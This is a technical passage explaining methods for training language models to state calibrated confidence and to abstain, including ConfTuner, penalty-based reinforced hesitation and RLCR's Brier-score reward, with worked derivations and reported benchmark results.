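Probes and readouts require access to the model's internals. Most people see only the text of the reply, so developers also train models to state their confidence more accurately there, as a number or phrase. Ordinary supervised training needs examples of the right output, but developers can use an answer key only to check whether an answer was right, not how likely it was to be right. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a target confidence by changing the loss. Other methods estimate a target confidence, then train the model to write it.

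### The tokenized Brier score

In ConfTuner, the model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". Before it writes the number, the program reads the logits of the tokens for 0 to 100 and applies a softmax to those 101 logits alone, which gives each value $i$ a probability $q_i$. A grader marks the answer right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$), and the loss is

$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i\left(y-\frac iN\right)^2,\qquad N=100$$

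This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its number from these probabilities. Because the program computes the average exactly instead of sampling, Fan and colleagues' objection that training can't pass a gradient through a sampled number doesn't apply.

The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of value $k$ is $q_k(e_k-\bar e)$, where $q_k$ is the model's probability for $k$, $e_k$ is the squared error of $k$, and $\bar e$ is the average squared error weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the model puts 0.8 on "90" and 0.2 on "50", and its answer is wrong. The squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, with a weighted average of 0.698. The slope is 0.09 for "90" and −0.09 for "50", so a training step moves probability from "90" to "50". Because the slope is proportional to $q_k$, the logit of "20" barely moves if the model almost never writes "20", even when 20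 would be the best value.

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected squared error of a confidence $c$ is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, as in the proof for the ordinary Brier score. The tokenized score is a weighted average of these errors, and a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest member. The minimum therefore puts all the probability on the value nearest $p$. For $p=0.7$:

| What the model writes | Expected loss |
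|---|---|
| Always 70 | 0.21 |
| Always 60 | 0.22 |
| Always 90 | 0.25 |
| 50 and 90 equally often | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues used a scale of 0 to 9 for two of their three models. Each number on the scale stands for that many ninths, so the best choice for $p=0.7$ is 6, or 0.667.

The formula uses only the outcome $y$, so nobody has to label confidence. If the model gets seven of ten questions right but can't tell which seven, stating 70 for all ten gives the smallest total error.

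### ConfTuner's results

Li and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require several steps of reasoning, using one answer per question. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. They tested the adapters on HotpotQA and on four datasets they hadn't used for training: GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, whose questions don't state the reasoning steps needed to answer them.

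The table compares ConfTuner with three alternatives, with results averaged over the five sets. The ensemble queries the model three times and averages its stated confidences. SaySelf trains on targets derived from the agreement among 100 replies per question. LACIE trains the model to prefer replies that are right and confident, or wrong and unsure.

| Method | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, Qwen2.5 7B | ECE, Ministral 8B | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Ministral |
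|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.277 | 0.378 | 0.439 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 0.522 |
| Ensemble | 0.276 | 0.360 | 0.417 | 0.593 | 0.613 | 0.595 |
| SaySelf | 0.249 | 0.341 | 0.406 | 0.592 | 0.619 | 0.574 |
| LACIE | 0.239 | 0.340 | 0.368 | 0.623 | 0.646 | 0.580 |
| ConfTuner | 0.108 | 0.287 | 0.188 | 0.674 | 0.686 | 0.681 |

ConfTuner had the best averages throughout, but its gains varied a lot. On HotpotQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041, while Qwen's fell from 0.631 to 0.421. Qwen answered 29% of those questions correctly, so if it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence after training still averaged about 71%. The proof shows where the loss is lowest but doesn't guarantee that training reaches that point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data, architecture and optimisation also matter.

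For Llama, most of the improvement was in the level of confidence. When the original model judged whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "True" had an AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.674, but an ECE of 0.343. Training also lowered accuracy on all five sets, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points.

Calibration also depended on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on the mathematics problems of GSM8K instead, its average ECE was 0.148, and on HotpotQA it was 0.231. Asking for the confidence before the answer raised the average ECE from 0.108 to 0.177, which suggests the model uses the answer it has just written to judge its confidence.

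ConfTuner's loss applies only to the final confidence number, but reasoning models often mention a confidence while they are still thinking. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) criticises ConfTuner for leaving these earlier numbers untrained, so that a model can reach one confidence in its reasoning and then report another.

### Training on targets built in advance

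In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a target confidence for each answer. They divided arithmetic problems into narrow types, for example by operation and number of digits, and set the target for every problem of a type to the share of those problems that GPT-3 solved. They note that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because most two-digit multiplication is hard for GPT-3. Such targets are calibrated on average, but they can't separate right from wrong answers within a type.

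After training on addition and subtraction, GPT-3's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better) on new questions with several right answers, compared with 0.341 for the constant confidence that best fitted the training set. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153. The model's token probabilities before this training scored 0.104 on the same problems.

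A method from March 2026 gives each question its own target. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, work in three stages:

1. The model answers each training question several times. A program turns the answers into embeddings and computes their von Neumann entropy, the measure that kernel language entropy also uses.
2. Platt scaling, fitted on held-out answers marked right or wrong, converts the entropy into a probability of error, $u_{\text{cal}}$.
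3. The model sees a question and a fixed answer, writes out its reasoning about the uncertainty, and states a probability of error $u$. Reinforcement learning pays $1-\max(0.05,\,|u-u_{\text{cal}}|)$.

The third stage isn't strictly supervised training, but its target is still a number computed in advance. This makes it safe to score stated confidence by its absolute difference from the target. The model scores best by reporting the target or anything within 0.05 of it, whereas scoring by the absolute difference from a right-or-wrong outcome would reward exaggeration.

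At run time, the model writes one confidence estimate instead of sampling many answers. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, this training cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.420 to 0.072, compared with 0.157 for a version trained with a Brier reward on the outcomes. The gap was wider on GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, where the ECE was 0.032 and the Brier version's was 0.333. The Brier version was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the training tasks, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.815. Jenane and colleagues tested only one model. Since a fully optimised Brier reward would also produce calibrated confidences on familiar questions, the result may mean only that the smoother target is easier to learn.

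Xi and colleagues found that training on a more accurate target isn't always better. They fitted a linear probe to the hidden state between a model's reasoning and its answer, using graded TriviaQA answers. The model then answered each training question 20 times, and a program replaced every confidence in the text with the probe's score. In one example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British European City of Culture with 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow, and the program changed 85 to 66. A second model discarded replies whose wording clashed with the new number, and the researchers trained the base model from the same family on the rest.

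Training Qwen to state a probe's score as its confidence lowered its expected calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets of factual questions. The share of right answers among sampled responses was a better estimate of accuracy, but training on it produced a less calibrated model. Xi and colleagues argue that the probe's score contains only what the hidden state encodes, which the model can learn to read, while the sampled share also varies in ways the model can only memorise. However, the probe mostly detects whether the model knows the answer to a question. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.650, so the trained model probably can't pick out the right answer among its own attempts.

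Supervised training can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with CalibSFT, which teaches the model to use the full range of confidences.

### Changing the language modelling loss

Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, leave stated numbers aside and train the token probabilities. At each position in the training text, they check whether the model's most likely token, with probability $P_i$, is the correct one. $H_i$ is the entropy over the whole vocabulary at that position. With $C$ for the positions where the model is right and $\tilde C$ for those where it is wrong, the loss is

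$$-\frac{1}{|\tilde C|}\sum_{i\in\tilde C}P_i\ln(\tanh H_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}(1-P_i)\ln(1-\tanh H_i)$$

Tanh maps the entropy to the range from 0 to 1. If the top token has a probability of 0.95 and the entropy is 0.2, the position contributes 0.01 when the token is right and 1.54 when it is wrong, before averaging. Training therefore spreads out the probabilities where the model makes mistakes and sharpens them elsewhere.

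Unlike ConfTuner's loss, this one isn't a proper scoring rule. It averages over right and wrong tokens separately, so a model that gave every token the same probabilities would have the same loss whether 10% or 40% of its tokens were wrong. Evidence that it improves calibration therefore has to come from experiments, and their results varied. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new loss lowered Llama-2-7B's ECE from 0.034 to 0.009 on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, and from 0.241 to 0.209 on TriviaQA. It also made semantic entropy better at detecting wrong answers, raising its AUROC from 0.689 to 0.774 on CoQA but only from 0.837 to 0.842 on TriviaQA.

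### What "unlikely" means to a model

People more often express doubt in words than in percentages, and some of ConfTuner's training carries over to words. Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama to express its uncertainty in its own words, then had GPT-4o convert phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. The average ECE was 0.148, but readers may assign different percentages to these phrases than GPT-4o did.

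Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven phrases expresses, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people, although people disagree widely about that word. If a model writes "side effects are unlikely" and uses "unlikely" for the same probability it gave when asked, a patient will take the risk to be lower than the model's estimate. The difference may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

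Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use the phrases consistently. Each model chose a phrase for a random number from 0 to 100, then converted the phrase back into a number in a separate conversation. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Mistral-7B was off by 27, more than the 25 it would average by answering 50 every time. These tests involve phrases on their own, so they don't show whether a model chooses the right phrase for its own answers.

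### Matching hedges to the model's own variation

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train a model to use hedges that match its confidence. The model answers each question ten times, and its confidence in each answer is the share of the other answers that don't contradict it, so the method needs no answer key. A fixed table, based on research into how people interpret hedging words, converts this share into a hedge, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, and "certain" above 0.90. A second model adds the hedge to the answer, and the first model trains on the results.

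The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between how sure a reply sounds and its sampled confidence, averaged so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Asking it to express its uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and training raised it to 0.78. Scores were similar on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Accuracy after training was 0.4 to 3.3 points lower than the original model's under the same prompt.

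On PopQA, 54% of the trained model's replies described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible". A reader will take "It is impossible that she directed the film" as a denial, when it is meant as a wild guess that she did.

The larger problem is that a faithful hedge can still mislead. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten runs, the table assigns "certain", and the reply scores perfectly on faithfulness. A model that is right 60% of the time and always writes "60%" is calibrated, but it is unfaithful on every question where all ten runs agree or only two do. Eikema and colleagues accept that faithful hedges can mislead, because they think earlier training should make the answers correct. They also argue that calibration training adds new knowledge about the task and may overwrite what the model believes. Their approach is more useful for studying the model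 than for deciding whether to act on its answer.

Faithfulness and calibration coincide when a model is semantically calibrated, but many instruction-tuned models, the kind Eikema and colleagues start from, repeat the same answer more often than they are right. Suppose such a model gives the same answer in 90% of its runs but is right on only 60% of such questions. Their table assigns "very likely", but "likely" would match the model's accuracy. A developer with graded answers could correct this by converting the share of matching samples into a measured accuracy before choosing the phrase, much as Jenane and colleagues do with Platt scaling.

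## Penalising wrong answers so that the model may abstain

A model trained to state its confidence still answers every question, even when the answer is doubtful. Developers can instead let it abstain, for instance by writing "I don't know", and choose rewards that favour abstaining when an answer is probably wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the best-known argument for this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, first circulated as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages hallucinations, by which they mean confident, plausible falsehoods.

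### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that has no idea when someone's birthday is will score higher on average by naming a random day, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than by admitting it doesn't know.

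Correctness-only reinforcement learning uses these rewards, and so do most benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower (3 or 4 points) than a reply with factual errors (5 or 6).

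This scoring can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told in the prompt that abstaining earned no credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

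Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Its error rate fell from about 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. These results show that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models it causes.

Models will need to abstain however much they know, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. Pre-training also leaves gaps in a model's knowledge. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in error-free training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should give false birthdays for at least about 20% of people. The proof applies the Good-Turing estimate to facts in the training data rather than to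 sampled answers.

### A penalty with a known break-even point

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, where $L=t/(1-t)$ for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then earns, on average,

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. For $t=0.75$, the penalty is 3. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance it earns 0.2, so the model should answer. For penalties of 1 and 9, the break-even points are 50% and 90%.

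Giving $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions. In the example, abstaining earns 0.75 and answering earns 0.70 on average.

Some human exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each benchmark question should state its penalty, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when a test rewards guessing and abstain when errors are heavily penalised, and nobody would have to choose one penalty for every situation.

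### Telling a model the penalty isn't enough

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts stated the penalty for a wrong answer, from 1 to 100, and asked the model to maximise its expected score. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model abstained in about 70,000 replies, although the models got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong. Some models did respond to the penalty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

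Training for reasoning seems to have made models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, for example because they contain a false premise or leave out necessary information. Reasoning training degraded abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models often fail to abstain when a problem can't be solved, even though they represent internally whether it can be.

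Newer models respond more to a stated penalty. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions with open rubrics to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. They still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. SimpleQA's obscure questions may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

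### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues propose reinforced hesitation, which makes the penalty for wrong answers part of the reward in reinforcement learning. For each penalty, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset. The table shows the results on 2,538 other problems, with 16 answers to each.

| Penalty | Break-even confidence | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right among answered |
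|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and right answers by only 0.9. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points, but right answers by 19. That is still an improvement if one error does as much harm as ten right answers do good, but not if errors matter much less than that. The researchers used the same 2,538 problems to choose which stage of each training run to report, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new problems.

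They also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it solved about 84% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 10 abstained on roughly 5% to 15% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, although the prompts didn't say which were hard. An appendix contradicts some of these figures, describing abstention as near zero for penalties up to 5. The MATH results are therefore firmer evidence.

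### One model for users who accept different risks

A student checking homework may accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a doctor may want 95%. Training a separate model for each level of risk is expensive, so both research groups also tried to train a single model that adjusts to a penalty or threshold stated in the prompt.

Neither attempt succeeded. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the stated penalty from 0 to 10, their model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew $t$ at random between 0 and 1 for each training question. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, hardly responded to $t$, and it abstained too often even at $t=0$, where it should always have answered.

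If a model ignores the stated number, training it is equivalent to training with the average penalty. The penalties used by Mohamadi and colleagues (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) average 3.6, and a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the adjustable one. This may also explain the excessive abstention in the other experiment. The penalty there, $t/(1-t)$, grows so fast as $t$ approaches 1 that its average over all $t$ is infinite, so a model that ignored $t$ would have little reason ever to answer.

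Wu and colleagues got better results by separating the confidence estimate from the decision to abstain. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $p$, and a program withholds the answer if $p$ is below the user's threshold $t$. The reward averages the threshold rewards over all values of $t$, which makes it a proper scoring rule for $p$. Users can then change the threshold without retraining the model or running it again.

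They also tested the critic, a second network that their reinforcement learning algorithm trains to predict the reward. Its prediction at the end of an answer can serve as a confidence score. The table compares both approaches on SimpleQA and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The Qwen models were trained only on mathematics. The table reports a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | Accuracy, BeyondAIME | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, SimpleQA | ECE | AUROC |
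|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Correctness-only training | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | not given | not given | not given |
| Trained stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

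On mathematics, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, and it was no less accurate than after training on correctness alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects, but the SimpleQA results support this only in part. At a 50% threshold, the trained model made the right decision on 54% of the questions, either by answering correctly or by withholding a wrong answer. It could answer fewer than 6% of the questions correctly, so it must have given wrong answers to at least 40%. Always abstaining would have been the right decision on 94% of them.

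### Abstaining too often

A high penalty can teach a model to stop answering. In the puzzle experiment, the model abstained on every question when the penalty was 20. The break-even point is then 95%, so early in training, when the model still makes many mistakes, almost every attempt loses points on average. The algorithm learns by comparing the scores of several replies to the same question, and once every reply is "I don't know", they all earn 0 and there is no difference to learn from. With a penalty of 10, the model recovered, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles at step 80 of training but on about 10% by step 300.

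Even after recovering, the model trained with a penalty of 10 withheld answers it could have given. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a puzzle that the penalty-free model solved every time, while the penalised model abstained in 72% of its attempts. In another case, the penalty-free model was right 87.5% of the time and the penalised model never answered. Abstaining in the second case is consistent with the rule, because 87.5% is below the break-even point of 91%, but abstaining in the first gave up correct answers for no benefit.

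The decision to abstain was also inconsistent from run to run, so a program can recover many answers by asking again. When a program put each question to the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About 15 of every 19 former abstentions became right answers, although under this penalty the model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 50%.

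Another way to recover answers is to pass the question to a less cautious model. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues queried their five models in order from the highest penalty to the lowest and stopped at the first answer. This answered 90.0% of questions correctly with an average of 1.58 queries, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 answers by the penalty-free model. But 10% of the answers were wrong, so most of the protection against wrong answers was lost. Leaving out the penalty-free model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, hardly different from using the penalty-1 model alone.

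A model can also withhold only part of a reply. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models to give only the parts they can reliably get right. Wu and colleagues keep the whole solution but highlight doubtful steps. They check only the final answer during training, and use the lowest confidence in any step as the confidence in the whole solution. This encourages the model to assign low confidence to the step most likely to be wrong. On BeyondAIME, the AUROC for separating right steps from wrong ones rose from 0.617 to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right.

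### What an abstention leaves out

If a model abstains below a confidence threshold, its response shows only which side of the threshold its confidence is on. At a threshold of 75%, an answer may have a confidence of 76% or 99%, and an "I don't know" may have a confidence of 74% or 5%. A reader who accepts less risk can't tell which answers to discard, and a reader who accepts more risk doesn't see some answers that would have been useful.

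Asking the same question at several thresholds would narrow the range. If a model answers at 75% and abstains at 90%, its confidence should lie between the two. This works only if the model responds reliably to the stated threshold, which neither training experiment achieved.

Mohamadi and colleagues reply that someone who knows how harmful an error would be needs only the model's decision to answer or abstain, and that training for this one decision may be easier than training for accurate confidence at every level. Kalai and colleagues add that a model can be perfectly calibrated while giving only wrong answers, if it gives each one a confidence of 0%. Withholding those answers may be safer when readers ignore warnings.

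To test the first claim, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their reinforced hesitation models with one trained on RLCR's Brier score reward. They let the RLCR model answer only when its confidence reached the break-even point. The models scored almost equally without a penalty, but at a penalty of 10, the reinforced hesitation model scored 0.186 points more per question. It got 62.9% of questions right and 2.8% wrong, while the RLCR model got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong.

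About a third of that gap came from raising the RLCR model's cut-off from 83% to 91%, which made the model withhold answers that were right about 92% of the time, slightly above the break-even point. A developer who uses stated confidence this way should therefore use graded answers to choose the cut-off.

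## Reinforcement learning with a Brier score reward

Reinforced hesitation trains a model for one level of risk. If the model also writes how sure it is, a single reward can cover every level. The best-known example is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

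$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Training that rewards only correctness, $y$, gives the model no incentive to express doubt, as Damani explains in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*.

### Why the honest number pays best

Suppose the answer is right with probability $p$. The expected squared error of the confidence is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, as in the proof for the Brier score, so the expected reward is

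$$\mathbb E[R]=p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest at confidence $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With $q=p$, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

With $p=0.4$, a model that reports a confidence of 0.4 gets an expected reward of 0.16. Reporting 0.9 for the same answer reduces the expected reward to 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, and reporting 0 reduces it to 0.

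The reward is also equivalent to a series of bets, which connects it to the penalties for wrong answers. For every threshold $t$ below $q$, the model bets that its answer is right. It wins $1-t$ if the answer is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong. These are the payoffs of the penalty scheme multiplied by $1-t$. Adding them up over all thresholds and doubling the total gives

$$2\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt=2qy-q^2=y-(q-y)^2$$

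When $p=0.4$, bets at thresholds below 0.4 have a total expected gain of 0.16. A model that outputs 0.9 also takes the bets at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, which have a total expected loss of 0.25.

As a side effect, RLCR rewards progress on hard questions less than progress on easy ones. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. With correctness-only training, either improvement adds 0.1.

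Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties creates the same two incentives, if the reward for a correct answer is large enough. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so a reward that includes it can be higher for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence than for an honest guess. As with ConfTuner, the proof identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

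### Training on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. Each original question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed for the answer. Each modified question has eight paragraphs. A third of the modified questions keep both relevant paragraphs, a third keep one, and a third keep neither, so the paragraphs often don't contain enough information to answer with confidence.

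One altered question is about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, which none of its paragraphs states. Based on his appearances in French and Italian films, the trained model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. The answer key has "Lithuanian-born French", and on HotpotQA an answer counts as right only if it matches the key exactly. The model therefore learns to predict whether its answer will match the key, which can be less likely than a person accepting the answer.

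The training algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question. The model writes 32 responses at a temperature of 0.7, and the program subtracts their average reward from each one's own. Responses with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely. With four responses instead of 32, the calculation might look like this:

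| Response | RLCR reward | Minus the average | Minus the average, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.77 | +0.5 |
| Right, confidence 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.53 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.03 | −0.5 |

Correctness-only training treats the two wrong responses alike, while RLCR discourages the confident one four times as strongly. GRPO normally also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues left that step out because they thought it might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. They also rewarded the model for writing all four parts in the right order.

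### Results on HotpotQA and six other question sets

The main test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present. Damani and colleagues also tested the models on TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GPQA, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH, none of which they had used for training. The correctness-only model had not learned to state a confidence, so a program added a request for one after its answer.

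The table includes three other ways to get a confidence for the correctness-only model's answers: training a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge them, fitting a linear probe to the hidden state, and averaging the answer's token probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
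| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-only model. Their accuracies differed by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points for each model. The correctness-only model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in practically every answer. Qwen2.5-7B was badly overconfident even before training, with an ECE of 0.53. This doesn't contradict the evidence that base models are calibrated, because that evidence concerns token probability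 and sampled confidence, not the numbers a model writes.

RLCR's AUROC was 0.80 on 500 altered questions like those in training, compared with 0.69 on the original questions. Missing paragraphs are probably an easy clue that an answer is wrong, and the original questions lack this clue.

RLCR had the best average calibration on the six other sets, but its average ECE of 0.21 was still high. A model that gave the same answers and always stated 50% confidence would have had an average ECE of 0.23. RLCR was overconfident on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time with an ECE of 0.34, and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91% of the time with an ECE of 0.30. If it was overconfident at nearly all confidence levels on SimpleQA and underconfident at nearly all levels on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second, a difference of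 only 15 points compared with 79 points in accuracy.

Much of the improvement in ECE on unfamiliar tasks may therefore come from moving confidence towards the middle. The gain in discrimination is more informative, because always writing 50% would give an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25, while RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68 and a Brier score of 0.21. The correctness-only model had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but a model that always claims near certainty looks calibrated on any task where it is usually right.

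RLCR's higher average accuracy on these sets came almost entirely from the two mathematics sets. Its answers to obscure factual questions were no more reliable. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, all three models named the wrong person; the winner was Annick Bricaud. The base model stated a confidence of 95% and the correctness-only model 100%, while the RLCR model stated 25%, which gives a reader reason to check its answer.

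The results varied with the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after correctness-only training. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 and 0.36, so most of the overconfidence remained. On the six other datasets, Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.17 after RLCR and 0.29 after correctness-only training. In Xi and colleagues' lightly tuned attempt with a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout training. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, one obstacle is that the algorithm learns only from the confidence values the model happens to write.

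### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

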